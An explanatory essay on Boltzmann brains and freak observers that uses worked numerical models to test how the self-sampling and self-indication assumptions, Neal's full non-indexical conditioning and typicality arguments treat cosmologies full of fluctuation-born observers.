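# Boltzmann brains and anthropic reasoning: what freak observers show about SSA, SIA and typicality

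## What are Boltzmann brains, and why did freak observers seem to call for the self-sampling assumption?

A Boltzmann brain is a conscious observer that forms through a random fluctuation of matter or fields, and whose apparent memories record no real past. It is named after Ludwig Boltzmann, the Austrian physicist who suggested in the 1890s that the orderly region of space around us might be a chance fluctuation. Nobody has detected a Boltzmann brain, but they matter because some cosmological theories predict enormous numbers of them, far more than the number of ordinary observers, who evolved and whose memories record real events. If there are enough Boltzmann brains, some of them, called duplicates of you in this report, will have exactly the evidence you have now.

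Anthropic reasoning is the study of how to reason when part of what you know concerns your own place in the world. An example is deciding whether the fact that you have your evidence counts for a theory that predicts a great many duplicates of you, against it, or neither way. The two main rules are the self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA). Under SSA, you reason as if you were a random member of some set of observers who actually exist. Under SIA, you give more weight to a theory the more observers with your evidence it predicts. SSA tends to count against cosmologies full of Boltzmann brains, while SIA tends to favor them. The question is whether either result is a reason to give up the rule that yields it.

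### How a universe fills up with brains

Boltzmann's statistical account of heat explains why fluctuations happen. It groups together the microscopic arrangements of a system that look the same from outside. The entropy of a group is, up to a constant, the logarithm of the number of arrangements in it. A gas spread evenly through a box has vastly more possible arrangements than a gas bunched in one corner, so molecules moving at random will very probably spread out and stay spread out. A drop in entropy of size ΔS has a probability proportional to e^(−ΔS), which is minute for any noticeable drop but still above zero, so the gas will bunch up in the corner if the box is left alone for long enough.

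Boltzmann's opponents objected that entropy cannot always rise in a system that eventually returns to where it began. One of his replies was that the universe as a whole might be at equilibrium, except for occasional regions the size of our galaxy that have fluctuated away from it. Living things could only find themselves in such a region. In *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, Carroll (2017) describes this as arguably the first use of the anthropic principle in modern science and explains what went wrong with it.

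Small fluctuations are exponentially more common than large ones. Arthur Eddington pointed out in 1931 that observers produced by a fluctuation should therefore expect to see only as much order as their existence requires, which is far less than a galaxy's worth. Richard Feynman made a similar point in his lectures at Caltech. On Boltzmann's hypothesis, he said, we should find disorder whenever we look at a new part of the world. Andreas Albrecht and Lorenzo Sorbo later concluded from this reasoning that the smallest fluctuation that counts as an observer is a lone brain, with whatever else thinking strictly requires, surrounded by equilibrium.

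Carroll gives two conditions for a universe to have a Boltzmann-brain problem. It must undergo random fluctuations that could create conscious observers, and it must last much longer than 10^(10^66) years. That figure comes from estimating how often brains would appear, assuming that a working brain needs at least Avogadro's number of protons and neutrons, about 6 × 10^23. In the far future of a universe like ours, the leftover radiation has a temperature of roughly 10^−33 electronvolts, so each of its particles carries about that much energy, and making the brain uses up some 10^66 of them. This lowers the entropy by about 10^66, so brains appear at a rate of something like e^(−10^66). The exponent is so large that it hardly matters whether the rate is per second or per billion years.

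He then compares two hypothetical universes, each with the volume of the part of ours that we can observe. Universe A lasts about 10^18 seconds, roughly the present age of our own. Universe B lasts e^(10^122) seconds, the time such a system takes to return close to its starting state. Both contain the same ordinary observers, numbering somewhere between 10^11 (the number of humans who have lived so far) and 10^124 (a generous allowance for advanced civilizations that run simulated minds). The expected number of Boltzmann brains is effectively zero in A and about e^(10^122) in B. The share of observers who are Boltzmann brains is nearly always very close to 0 or very close to 1, whatever one assumes about what a conscious brain needs or how common alien life is.

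Natural selection makes brains far more easily than chance does, but only given a biosphere, and a biosphere exists only because the early universe had extremely low entropy. Starting from equilibrium, a fluctuation that produces a whole biosphere is enormously less likely than one that produces a single brain. The same reasoning explains why a Boltzmann brain's memories are worthless. An ordinary photograph of a birthday party matches a party that took place, but a photograph can fluctuate into existence without any party, and producing the party as well would require a much larger drop in entropy.

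Whether our universe meets the two conditions is in dispute. In the standard cosmological model, a constant vacuum energy makes space expand forever at an accelerating rate. Matter thins out to nothing, but quantum effects leave a tiny fixed temperature, so the result resembles Boltzmann's eternal warm box. Carroll, Kimberly Boddy and Jason Pollack argue that brains would still not form there, because this kind of empty space settles into a quantum state that does not change with time, and nothing happens in an unchanging state. Critics reply that this depends on a contestable view of what it takes for something to "happen" in quantum mechanics. The vacuum may also decay into another form before any brain has had time to appear. Boltzmann brains are therefore a serious possibility under current physics, but not a settled consequence of it. Carroll also objects that theories that do predict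 them are cognitively unstable, meaning that nobody could both believe such a theory and have good reasons for believing it.

### Why a big enough world seems untestable

The philosopher Bostrom (2002) discussed observers produced by chance in *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds* because he wanted to know how anyone could test a theory on which the world is very large. His term "freak observer" is broader than "Boltzmann brain" and covers any observer whom chance produces and whose observations may mislead about the world. In his main example, a black hole emits the observer. Black holes give off radiation at random, so each has a tiny chance of emitting any given object, including a human brain in a particular state. A brain could also form by chance in a gas cloud. If the world contains infinitely many black holes, then with probability one, every observation that a human being could make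 is made by somebody somewhere.

Let B be the claim that we live in a Big World, one large and random enough for this to be so. Let T be a theory compatible with B, and let E be the statement that somebody makes a certain observation. Bayes's theorem gives

P(T | E and B) = P(E | T and B) × P(T | B) / P(E | B).

In a Big World, somebody almost certainly makes the observation whether or not T is true. P(E | T and B) and P(E | B) are therefore both close to 1, so they cancel in Bayes' theorem, and learning E leaves the probability of T almost unchanged.

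Theory T1 predicts that the cosmic background radiation, the faint afterglow of the Big Bang, has a temperature of 2.7 kelvin, which is the value astronomers find. Theory T2 predicts 3.1 kelvin. If T2 is true and the world is big, some observers still read 2.7 on their instruments, either because they are hallucinating brains or because they live where a fluctuation has altered the local temperature. It is therefore practically certain on both theories that somebody reads 2.7. If that were our only evidence, all the radio astronomy ever done would leave T1 and T2 as plausible as they were before.

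This problem goes well beyond Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine's familiar point that one can always save a theory by adjusting some other assumption. They showed that rival theories can be logically compatible with the same data, but here the rivals also make the data equally probable. The problem also differs from ordinary skepticism about the senses, because the claim is that every possible illusion does occur, not just that one might. The derivation doesn't restrict T to cosmology, so the problem applies to every empirical question. Bostrom treats the conclusion as absurd and looks for the faulty step.

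One assumption we could reject is that a hallucination counts as an observation. But insisting that our observations come from real instruments helps very little, because random processes can produce a thermometer along with the brain that reads it. Even if T2 is true, some observers will correctly measure 2.7 in their own unusual surroundings. Requiring real instruments might protect claims about things too large to form by chance, such as superclusters of galaxies, but most of science concerns smaller things.

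Bostrom's repair is to restate the evidence to include the fact that *we* read 2.7, not only that somebody does. Philosophers call this kind of first-person information indexical. To use it, we need a rule for how probable a theory makes it that we, in particular, see what we see. Bostrom proposes SSA, which says that observers should reason as if they were randomly sampled from a set of observers called their reference class. For this argument, he takes that class to be everyone who ever exists. Nearly every competent astronomer reads 2.7 if T1 is true, but only the deluded and those in unusual places do if T2 is true. A random observer is therefore far more likely to get that reading on T1, so our reading again counts as evidence for T1.

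A smaller case shows the arithmetic. God tosses a fair coin and creates three people in three rooms. On heads, two have black beards and one has a white beard; on tails, one has a black beard and two have white beards. You look in the mirror and see a black beard. Under SSA, the probability of seeing a black beard is 2/3 on heads and 1/3 on tails, so your credence in heads should rise from 1/2 to 2/3. Bostrom says that these probabilities describe only what it is reasonable to believe, and that no cosmic lottery assigns souls to bodies.

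*The Self-Sampling Assumption in Science*, a chapter of Bostrom's book *Anthropic Bias* (2002), adds that physicists had relied on some such rule for decades without stating it. Eddington's objection to Boltzmann's hypothesis is an example. The hypothesis is compatible with our seeing a large ordered region, since a few observers in a fluctuating universe would see one. The objection works only if we think it improbable that we are among those few.

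However, the repair depends on Bostrom's factual assumption that there are "trillions upon trillions" of regular observers for every freak one. In Carroll's universe B, the proportions are reversed.

### The two rules as formulas

Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, writes SSA and SIA in a common notation that makes it easy to see where they part. Your evidence, or epistemic situation, is everything you have to go on at a moment, apparent memories included. An exact physical duplicate of you therefore has the same evidence. (Strictly, Carlsmith counts observers-at-a-moment, but "observers" will do.) For each way the world might be, O, let pr(O) be its prior probability, n(O) the number of observers in it who have your evidence, and r(O) the number who belong to your reference class. Then:

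SSA: p(O) is proportional to pr(O) × n(O) / r(O)

SIA: p(O) is proportional to pr(O) × n(O)

Dividing each of these by the total over all the worlds under consideration turns them into probabilities. SSA favors theories on which a larger *fraction* of the reference class shares your evidence, while SIA favors theories on which a larger *number* of observers share it. Within a single world, both rules then apply a principle of indifference, which assigns equal credence to being each of the observers who have your evidence. If God has made ten exact copies of you and put them in ten numbered rooms, you should be 10% confident that you are in room 1.

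In one of Carlsmith's examples, God creates ten people whichever way a fair coin lands. On heads, one gets a red jacket and nine get blue; on tails, all ten get red. Your jacket is red. Under SSA you compare the fraction of people in red jackets, 1/10 on heads and 10/10 on tails. Under SIA you compare the number of them, 1 and 10. Both give a probability of 1/11 for heads. In another of his examples, God creates one person on heads and a million on tails, all in identical white rooms. Everyone in the reference class has your evidence either way, so the probability of heads stays at 1/2 under SSA. Under SIA it falls to about one in a million, because tails has a million times as many people in your position.

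So the rules give different results only when theories imply different sizes for the reference class. If T1 and T2 have the same total number of observers, r does not affect the comparison, and SIA favors the 2.7 kelvin theory exactly as strongly as SSA does. The freak-observer argument therefore shows that we need some rule that uses first-person evidence, but not that the rule must be SSA. Bostrom himself asks only for SSA "or something like it".

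### Conditioning on everything you remember

In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, the statistician Neal (2006) denies that we need a first-person rule at all. He particularly dislikes the reference class. Deciding whether it includes apes, or our descendants once they have computers in their heads, looks more like an ethical judgment than a factual one, and he thinks it ridiculous that such decisions should affect our beliefs about the universe. He also notes that the choice of class makes no difference if one accepts both SIA and SSA, as long as the class includes everyone who could have had your evidence. SIA, in Bostrom's original version, multiplies a theory's prior by r, the number of observers in the class, and SSA multiplies the result by n/r, where n is the number of observers with your evidence. This leaves the prior times n, so perhaps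 the reference class was never needed.

His alternative, full non-indexical conditioning, is to update on everything you know, but only in the form "someone with these memories exists". "Somebody reads 2.7" is poor evidence because somebody will read 2.7 whatever the temperature is. But you also remember the name of your kindergarten teacher and many other details, and in a universe of moderate size there is probably nobody else with exactly those memories. Such a person is far more likely to exist and have read 2.7 if the temperature really is 2.7 than if the reading came from a faulty instrument. The measurement is therefore evidence about the temperature again, without any need for sampling or a reference class.

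Neal applies this to errors more ordinary than brains from black holes. Any scientific result has perhaps at least a one-in-a-billion chance of being badly wrong through noise, incompetence or fraud, and the observable universe may well hold more than a billion inhabited planets. Somebody has therefore very likely already made a seriously misleading observation. Neal's method handles this version of the problem well, which seems to weaken Bostrom's claim that science needs something like SSA.

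The difficulty comes from the number of observers. Suppose each of N observers has a tiny chance ε of having exactly your memories. The probability that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − ε)^N. When εN is small, this is close to εN, so the method gives theories weight in proportion to how many observers they predict, just as SIA does. When εN is large, the probability is close to 1, so it is nearly the same for every theory that predicts that many observers.

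Neal knows this, and at first restricts his method to universes too small to contain a second observer with your memories. He estimates that a human brain has about 10^11 neurons, so if each stores a single bit, there are about 10^(30,000,000,000) possible sets of memories. On generous assumptions, the observable universe might hold 10^42 observers over its history. The universe would therefore have to be some 10^(29,999,999,958) times larger than the part we can see before a duplicate became likely. He thinks it safer to start below that limit, because thought experiments with fantastic premises tend to rely on unnoticed assumptions that the premises contradict.

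This is a reasonable warning about method, but it excludes Boltzmann brains. Neal's limit has an exponent of about 3 × 10^10, whereas the number of brains in Carroll's universe B is e^(10^122). Carlsmith objects that in a universe large enough to contain every physically possible state of evidence, a view like Neal's no longer gives any reason to favor theories on which your evidence is common over theories on which it is rare. Bostrom started from the same problem. Carlsmith finds this fault on a small scale in the jacket case. If the ten people are exact copies of one another apart from their jackets, somebody with a red jacket and your memories exists whether the coin landed heads or tails. Neal's method therefore leaves the probability of heads at 1/2, although a red jacket was ten times as likely on tails.

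### A model with two theories

Two invented theories illustrate the disagreement. Theory S describes a short-lived universe with 1,000 ordinary observers, exactly one of whom has your evidence. Theory L describes a long-lived universe with the same 1,000 ordinary observers and, long after they have gone, a billion Boltzmann brains, 1,000 of which are duplicates of you. Before you take your own position into account, nothing favors either theory.

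| | Theory S | Theory L |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Ordinary observers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Boltzmann brains | 0 | 1,000,000,000 |
| Observers with your evidence (n) | 1 | 1,001 |
| Observers of every kind | 1,000 | 1,000,001,000 |

The numbers are far too small to be realistic. In Carroll's universe B, the ratio of brains to ordinary observers is too large to write out in full. The share of brains that match you, one in a million here, is presumably much too high, since a randomly assembled brain is unlikely to contain a coherent life story. But the model keeps the feature that causes the trouble, which is that L has many more observers with your evidence than S has, yet they make up a smaller share of its observers. Full non-indexical conditioning cannot separate the two theories, because each guarantees that someone has your evidence. You can apply SIA using only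 the counts in the table, but SSA also requires r, which depends on whether you include a billion Boltzmann brains, nearly all of them with experiences unlike yours, in your reference class.

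## Does the self-sampling assumption rule out cosmologies full of Boltzmann brains?

Many cosmologists reject any theory on which Boltzmann brains vastly outnumber ordinary observers. They argue that if such a theory were true, we would almost certainly be Boltzmann brains, and we are not. They seem to be applying SSA, since they treat us as a random draw from all actual observers. Whether SSA supports their argument depends on the reference class and on what we take our data to be.

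### The typicality argument

Carroll sets the argument out in Bayesian form before criticizing it. What matters is each theory's likelihood, meaning how probable our data are if the theory is true. The data here are that we seem to be ordinary observers, in surroundings that look like the aftermath of a low-entropy Big Bang. The argument takes the likelihood to be roughly the fraction of observers who are ordinary:

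P(data | theory) ≈ ordinary observers / (ordinary observers + Boltzmann brains)

The fraction of observers who are ordinary, rather than Boltzmann brains, is about 1 in Carroll's short-lived universe A and about e^(−10^122) in his long-lived universe B. This difference is large enough to outweigh almost any prior preference for B. In the model, the fraction is 1 under theory S and about one in a million under theory L, so the odds favor S by about a million to one.

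The formula gives the probability that you are ordinary, but your evidence is only that you seem to be ordinary. The 1,000 duplicates in theory L also seem ordinary to themselves, so under SSA they count among the observers with your evidence.

Suppose the reference class contains every observer. In S, 1 observer in 1,000 has your evidence. In L, 1,001 out of 1,000,001,000 do, or about one in a million. The odds are therefore about 999 to 1 for S, and your credence in L is about 0.1%. Nearly everyone who has your evidence in L is a duplicate, so your credence in being a Boltzmann brain is also about 0.1%. With this wide reference class, SSA counts heavily against L, but a thousand times less than the typicality formula suggested.

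The cosmologist Page (2017), in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, argues that ordinary Bayesian reasoning of this kind is all we need. He takes the likelihood of our data to be the share that one particular observation, ours, has among all the observations a theory predicts. Let there be N_O possible ordered observations, of the sort ordinary observers make, and a much larger number N_D of disordered ones, which only Boltzmann brains make. In Page's first theory there are no brains, and ordinary observers make each ordered observation n times. His second theory adds brains that make every possible observation, ordered or disordered, p times each. The likelihoods of our observation are then

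first theory: 1 / N_O

second theory: (n + p) / [(n + p)N_O + pN_D]

and the first is larger than the second by a factor of 1 + pN_D / [(n + p)N_O]. The brains do add copies of our observation, but they add far more observations of other kinds, so ours makes up a smaller share of the total.

Theories S and L fit this scheme if each ordinary observer has different evidence and the brains are spread evenly over a million possible states of evidence. Setting N_O = 1,000, N_D = 999,000, n = 1 and p = 1,000 gives a factor of 999, as before. The formula also shows that the factor cannot exceed 1 + N_D/N_O, which is 1,000 in the model, however large p becomes.

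| Brains in L | Duplicates among them | Odds for S if you knew you were ordinary | Odds for S under SSA, everyone in the class | Odds for S under SSA, only observers with your evidence in the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 1,001 to 1 | about 500 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | about 1 million to 1 | about 999 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 1 trillion | 1 million | about 1 billion to 1 | just under 1,000 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

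Every extra million brains adds one duplicate and 999,999 observers unlike you, and only the observers unlike you count against L. If all the brains in L were duplicates, SSA with the wide class would favor L by nearly 1,000 to 1.

Page doesn't see the ceiling as a problem, because he expects disordered observations to vastly outnumber ordered ones. But he points out that theories with Boltzmann brains are often simpler than their rivals, so they may deserve a higher prior. The brain-free theory ends up more probable only if the likelihood factor in its favor is larger than its rival's advantage in prior probability. Page thinks it usually will be.

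### Why duplicates are the real problem

Page also concedes that in many simple models, brains make most of the observations exactly like ours, so anyone who accepted such a model should think they are very probably a brain. In the model, if you became convinced of L, your credence in being a Boltzmann brain would be 1,000/1,001, or 99.9%. His argument only makes L unlikely, and it relies on brains whose experiences are nothing like yours to do so.

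Carroll doubts that we may use those other brains, because doing so lets us draw strong conclusions about remote parts of the universe without looking at them. He prefers to reason as if we were random members of the set of observers who have exactly our data, a proposal he takes from Neal. This amounts to using SSA with the narrowest reference class. Everyone in the class then has your evidence, so n/r is 1 for both S and L. The odds stay at 1 to 1, and your credence in being a Boltzmann brain is half of 99.9%, or about 50%.

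Having arms, legs and an office doesn't show that you are not a fluctuation, because they too can fluctuate into existence without the past you remember. So can the radiation entering a telescope. Carroll concludes that we have no data showing that we are not fluctuations, so the real difficulty is duplicates. He himself rejects these cosmologies on the grounds that they are cognitively unstable.

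### Waiting a few seconds

One natural reply is that you can test whether you are a Boltzmann brain by waiting a few seconds. A brain that has just formed in near-empty space will almost certainly fall apart or find its surroundings dissolving, so if the room is still here in five seconds, that seems to be excellent evidence that you are not such a brain. Srednicki and Hartle (2010), in *The Xerographic Distribution*, apply this test to a theory with one ordinary observer and many duplicates, combined with the assumption that you are equally likely to be any of them. Together these predict that your future will be very unlike your past. After a few seconds the prediction fails, so you should give up either the theory or the assumption of equal probability.

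Suppose that only one of the 1,000 duplicates in L lasts another second in orderly surroundings. You were certain to see order continue on S, but on L the chance was 2 in 1,001 if you were equally likely to be any of the 1,001 observers with your evidence. Seeing order continue would then seem to move the odds from even to about 500 to 1 in favor of S.

But this calculation assumes that you really were there a second ago. Your evidence for that is a memory of waiting and of nothing going wrong, and a brain can fluctuate into existence with that memory already in place. Under the model's assumptions, about one brain in a million has any given state of evidence, so L contains another 1,000 brains that have just formed with exactly the evidence you have after waiting. With these included, about 1,002 observers in L share your present evidence, and the narrow class again gives odds of 1 to 1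 and a 50% credence in being a brain.

The astronomer Lacki (2021) works through a more careful version in *The Noonday Argument*. His framework keeps your credences about physics separate from weights for where you might be, and updates both as the world continues to look stable. In his simplified example, the weights shift toward the locations of evolved observers, and credence shifts toward the cosmology that contains them. This happens faster than under SSA. If a fraction η of brains see a lasting world, SSA requires η to be much smaller than the ratio of evolved observers to brains, while Lacki's method only requires it to be smaller than the square root of that ratio.

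Lacki admits that this is still far too slow. He suggests that η might be far below e^(−10^25), but when there are e^(10^122) brains, even multiplying by η twice hardly changes the exponent. He also points out that brains that remember a stable minute may outnumber the observers who lived through one, so perhaps we should reset our credences about cosmology at every moment. Persistence is therefore evidence only for someone who can already trust their memory, which we can't assume here.

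### Were we selected at random?

A more basic objection is that we were not randomly drawn from a class of observers. In *Are We Typical?*, Hartle and Srednicki (2007) imagine two theories about life in the solar system. One predicts a large population of intelligent beings in Jupiter's atmosphere, and the other predicts none. If we assume we are typical, the fact that we are human is evidence against the Jovians. In Carroll's version, the two theories start out equally probable and the first predicts 10^12 Jovians. Assuming typicality then reduces the probability of Jovians to less than 1%, even though nobody has sent a probe to look for them.

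Hartle and Srednicki trace the mistake to a factor of H/(H + J) in the likelihood, where H is the number of humans and J the number of Jovians. That factor would be right if someone had picked an intelligent being at random from the whole solar system and found it to be human, but noticing that you are human involves no such random selection. Hartle and Srednicki point out that they are both human, and that it would clearly be wrong to multiply by the factor twice. They call this mistake the "selection fallacy". In their view, the correct likelihood is the probability that at least one instance of our data exists, and observers with different data are irrelevant to it. Under both S and L, someone certainly has your evidence, so their rule leaves the odds at 1 to 1.

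In a large universe, this rule brings back the problem that led Bostrom to SSA, since somebody almost certainly has your data whichever theory is true. Hartle and Srednicki accept that consequence, but Page considers it fatal. In *Typicality Defended* (2007), his reply to them, he insists that the likelihoods a theory assigns to all the possible observations must add up to 1. If one region of a universe contains an observer who sees D1 and 999 regions contain observers who see D2, the probability that somebody sees D1 is 1, and so is the probability that somebody sees D2, for a total of 2. These can't be probabilities of what *you* see, because you see only one of the two. Page's first-person likelihoods are 0.001 for D1 and 0.999 for D2.

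He agrees that no physical process selected us, but denies that this matters. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every outcome of a measurement happens in some branch of the universe, and nothing selects one of them. Physicists who hold that view still calculate as if one outcome were selected. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) interprets the sampling metaphor more modestly, to mean that before you consider what your memories contain, you know only that they must be among those the universe produces.

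In *Typicality Derived*, Page (2008) illustrates a problem with Hartle and Srednicki's rival rule. A billion widely separated observers each toss twenty coins, and yours all land tails. If the coins are fair, the chance of this was less than one in a million, so you have good reason to suspect that they aren't. Yet the probability that at least one of the billion observers gets twenty tails is 1 minus about 10^−414. Hartle and Srednicki's rule uses this second probability, so it treats your result as no evidence against fair coins. Page quotes Raphael Bousso, Ben Freivogel and I-Sheng Yang, who complained that under this rule we could not reject any theory until we knew how many other laboratories there were.

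Page has the better argument about the coins, but it does not settle the Jovian case. There are a billion coin-tossers whether the coins are fair or biased, so twenty tails is evidence of bias under any rule that uses first-person evidence, including SIA. The Jovian theories, however, differ in how many observers there are. Normalizing over every observation that anyone makes, as Page does, brings back the factor that Hartle and Srednicki objected to, and again leads to the conclusion that there are probably no Jovians. S and L also differ in how many observers they contain, so they are more like the Jovian case than the coin case.

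In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) would handle the coins without any sampling. She argues that scientific predictions usually give the probability that a particular system will be in one state given its earlier state, and rarely take the form "somebody somewhere will observe this". The number of similar systems elsewhere doesn't affect the probability for a particular system. A fair coin has one chance in 2^20 of giving *this* run of tails, however many other people are tossing coins.

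She mainly argues against what she calls pure self-locating credence, which is your credence about which observer you are when a world contains several subjectively identical ones. No physical process assigns you to one of them, so she thinks nothing makes such a credence correct and no assignment is rationally compelling. If she is right, the model's 50% is optional, because in L you may either spread your credence evenly over the ordinary observer and the 1,000 duplicates or be almost sure that you are the ordinary observer.

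Her argument does not apply directly to the 999 to 1 figure, because most of the brains behind it have experiences unlike yours. But in discussing a similar argument that we live in a computer simulation, she notes that once a reference class includes people with different experiences, you can ask how well your own experience fits each hypothesis. The number of other people then matters much less. Her treatment of predictions has a gap in the Boltzmann-brain case, since it requires a real record of the earlier state and a duplicate has none. To fill it, she suggests that we start by assuming we are not Boltzmann brains and see whether a coherent picture results.

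### The presumptuous physicist

Bostrom objected that SIA would let a presumptuous philosopher settle a question in cosmology without an experiment. *Boltzmann Brains and Anthropic Reference Classes (Updated)*, a LessWrong post, applies the same objection to SSA. Page has used typicality to argue that the universe will not last forever. The post suggests that if it is presumptuous to infer a large universe from one's own existence, it is equally presumptuous to infer a short-lived one.

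A small change to the model supports the charge. If we replace the billion Boltzmann brains in L with a billion aliens who evolved on other planets, have reliable memories, and have experiences nothing like yours, you become the only observer in L with your evidence. With the wide class, the odds for S then rise from 999 to 1 to about a million to one. SSA therefore penalizes a universe full of these aliens about a thousand times more heavily than one full of Boltzmann brains. The penalty is smaller for the brains because some of them duplicate your experiences, even though those duplicates are what make the brains worrying. SSA counts against L because L contains a large population of observers unlike you, regardless of whether their memories are false or whether you might be one of them.

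Lacki's "Presumptuous Solipsist" argument makes the same point against SSA with an unrestricted reference class. This version of SSA penalizes some theories by factors of more than 10^40, far more than normal observation could overcome. If astronomers announced the discovery of a society spanning a galaxy, you would have to conclude that they were lying, even if you had previously allowed only a one-in-a-billion chance that such data could be faked. Taken to its conclusion, this reasoning favors a world in which you are the only observer, since you would then be the most typical one.

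A defender of the wide reference class can reply, as Page does, that a theory's posterior probability depends on its prior as well as its likelihood. A theory with many observers may be so much simpler than its rivals that its higher prior makes up for its lower likelihood, and Page thinks this is why we rightly believe that other people exist. This answers the charge of solipsism if the priors favor simplicity strongly enough. It also weakens the case against Boltzmann brains, since a simple theory that predicts them may have a high enough prior too.

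### Leaving the brains out

The LessWrong post tries to save SSA by removing Boltzmann brains from the reference class. Bostrom requires the class to include everyone whose experience is indistinguishable from yours because, for all you know, you might be any of them. The post rejects this requirement, arguing that what a thought is about depends on its causes and not only on the state of the brain. On this view, you have beliefs about Barack Obama because a chain of events connects you to him. No such chain leads to a brain that has just formed in empty space, so even if its neurons match yours exactly, it has no beliefs about Obama and lacks evidence that you have.

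In the model, if you leave the brains out, one observer in 1,000 has your evidence on both theories. The odds are then 1 to 1, so SSA no longer rules L out. Your credence in being a Boltzmann brain is zero, even assuming L.

One commenter objected that a Boltzmann brain following the same advice would exclude itself from its own reference class and conclude that it was not itself. The author replied that such a brain is no more reasoning about cosmology than a rock is playing tic-tac-toe, and that the aim is not to refute skepticism, since the typicality argument already assumes that we are not Boltzmann brains. This is a fair reply to cosmologists who use that premise. But if you know that you are ordinary, you could also keep the brains in the class and treat your knowledge as data. The odds would then be a million to one against L, as in the table. L is therefore either unproblematic or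 almost impossible, depending on whether you use that knowledge to define the reference class or as data, and the theory of meaning gives no reason to prefer either use.

Srednicki and Hartle reach a similar position without any theory of meaning. They hold that a physical theory never specifies which copy of your data is you, so you have to add a probability distribution over the copies, which they call the xerographic distribution. It need not be uniform. Giving every Boltzmann brain zero weight amounts to a "working assumption" that our records are faithful. All science makes assumptions of this kind, and you can test this one together with the theory by checking their joint predictions. But this test also involves waiting a few seconds, so it has the same difficulty with memory.

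Carroll thinks this way of choosing weights is cheating. Restricting the distribution to ordinary observers relies on a fact about your origins that you can't check, and it favors the answer you wanted, whereas restricting it to observers who have your data uses only what you have to go on. The restriction to ordinary observers also rules out in advance some observers who are not hopelessly deceived. In a long-lived universe, a few fluctuations would be large enough to contain a whole galaxy, as Boltzmann imagined, and the people in them might work out the laws of physics more or less correctly.

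The proposal lacks an independent reason for unequal weights. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) offers one. It starts from a universal inductive prior, which roughly gives more weight to patterns that a short computer program could produce. Drawing on results by Marcus Hutter and Markus Müller, the paper argues that observers who reason this way will regard themselves as ordinary and make ordinary predictions, even if they know that their universe is full of Boltzmann brains. It adds that without some such bias, they would have to conclude that they were probably Boltzmann brains even in a universe that contained none. On this view, the number of Boltzmann brains a theory predicts is no reason to reject it. This avoids Carroll's complaint, because the weights don't depend on hidden facts about anyone's origins, but it gives up the random sampling on which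 SSA is based.

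## Does the self-indication assumption favor cosmologies full of Boltzmann brains?

In the model, SIA favors theory L, the one with Boltzmann brains. Under SIA, you multiply each theory's prior by the number of observers with your evidence, which is 1 in theory S and 1,001 in theory L. The odds are therefore 1,001 to 1 for L, and your credence in L is about 99.9%. By indifference, you divide that credence equally among L's 1,001 observers, 1,000 of whom are duplicates. This makes your credence in being a Boltzmann brain 1,000/1,002, or about 99.8%.

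| Brains in L | Duplicates among them | Odds for L under SIA | Credence in being a Boltzmann brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 2 to 1 | 33.3% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 1,001 to 1 | 99.8% |
| 1 trillion | 1 million | 1,000,001 to 1 | 99.9998% |

SSA with the wide reference class limits the odds against L to 1,000 to 1, but SIA sets no limit on the odds for L, because every added duplicate raises them. Carroll's long-lived universe B contains about e^(10^122) brains. Even if only one in 10^(30,000,000,000) of them has your memories, a fraction based on Neal's estimate of how many sets of memories are possible, the number of duplicates is still about e^(10^122). You could avoid concluding that you live in B only if your prior for B were smaller than about e^(−10^122), and no ordinary preference for one physical theory over another is that strong.

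Carroll describes SIA more mildly, as raising each theory's prior in proportion to the number of observers of every kind it contains. The typicality argument divides by the same number, so the two factors cancel. In the model, SIA favors L by about a million to one and the typicality argument disfavors it by about the same factor, so the odds return to even. On this account, SIA removes an argument against Boltzmann-brain cosmologies without supporting them.

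But the factors cancel only if your data include that you are an ordinary observer, and Carroll denies that we have such data. If the duplicates share all your evidence, they count too, and the odds go from even to 1,001 to 1 for L. The objection to SIA is therefore stronger than Carroll's formula suggests, but it depends entirely on the duplicates. If the billion brains were aliens with experiences nothing like yours, SIA would leave the odds even.

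### The presumptuous philosopher

Carroll sets SIA aside because of Bostrom's Presumptuous Philosopher thought experiment. On theory T1, the universe contains a trillion observers, and on theory T2 it contains a trillion trillion. The physical evidence favors neither, and scientists are about to run a cheap experiment to decide between them. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells them the experiment is unnecessary because T2 is already a trillion times more likely. Even if earlier experiments had favored T1 by a million to one, she would still favor T2 by a million to one. Carlsmith lists Bostrom, John Leslie, Milan Ćirković, Frank Arntzenius and Cian Dorr among the philosophers who treat this as a more or less decisive objection to SIA.

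The extra observers in T2 evolved in the usual way and have reliable memories. If the philosopher is right about the size of the universe, she can go on trusting her senses. In the Boltzmann-brain case, the same reasoning leads you to conclude that your memories are false.

It also makes your confidence much harder to change. A good enough experiment could change the presumptuous philosopher's mind, since a result a trillion trillion times more likely on T1 would outweigh the difference in numbers. Suppose astronomers test S against L with an instrument that never misleads an ordinary observer, and the result favors S. If S is true, one observer has all your evidence, including that result. If L is true, no ordinary observer does, but brains form with every state of evidence equally often, so 1,000 of them remember reading the result. The odds for L fall only from 1,001 to 1 to 1,000 to 1.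 But under SSA with the wide class, the experiment can settle the question for either S or L. A result for S leaves the odds at about 1,000 to 1 for S, and a result for L rules out S, because nobody in S would see it.

### Why Carlsmith still prefers SIA

Carlsmith agrees that the philosopher's confidence is a very bad result, but he argues that SSA produces equally extreme confidence in other cases. In one such case, God tosses a fair coin. On heads, God creates one person, in a red jacket. On tails, God creates one person in a red jacket and a million in blue. If you wake in the dark and can't see your jacket, SIA gives odds of about a million to one for tails, and SSA gives even odds. If the lights are on and your jacket is red, SIA gives even odds, and SSA gives odds of about a million to one for heads.

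Theory L combines the two situations. The duplicates are like the people in the dark, since you can't tell whether you are one of them. The other brains are like the people whose blue jackets you can see, since their experiences are plainly not yours. Only the duplicates affect your credence in Theory L under SIA, while under SSA with a wide reference class the effect comes mainly from the other brains.

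Bostrom hoped to keep the odds even both before and after the lights come on by narrowing the reference class, once they are on, to people who know that their jackets are red. Carlsmith replies that this narrower class would also keep the odds even in the earlier jacket case, where God creates the same number of people either way and Bostrom agrees that the odds should change.

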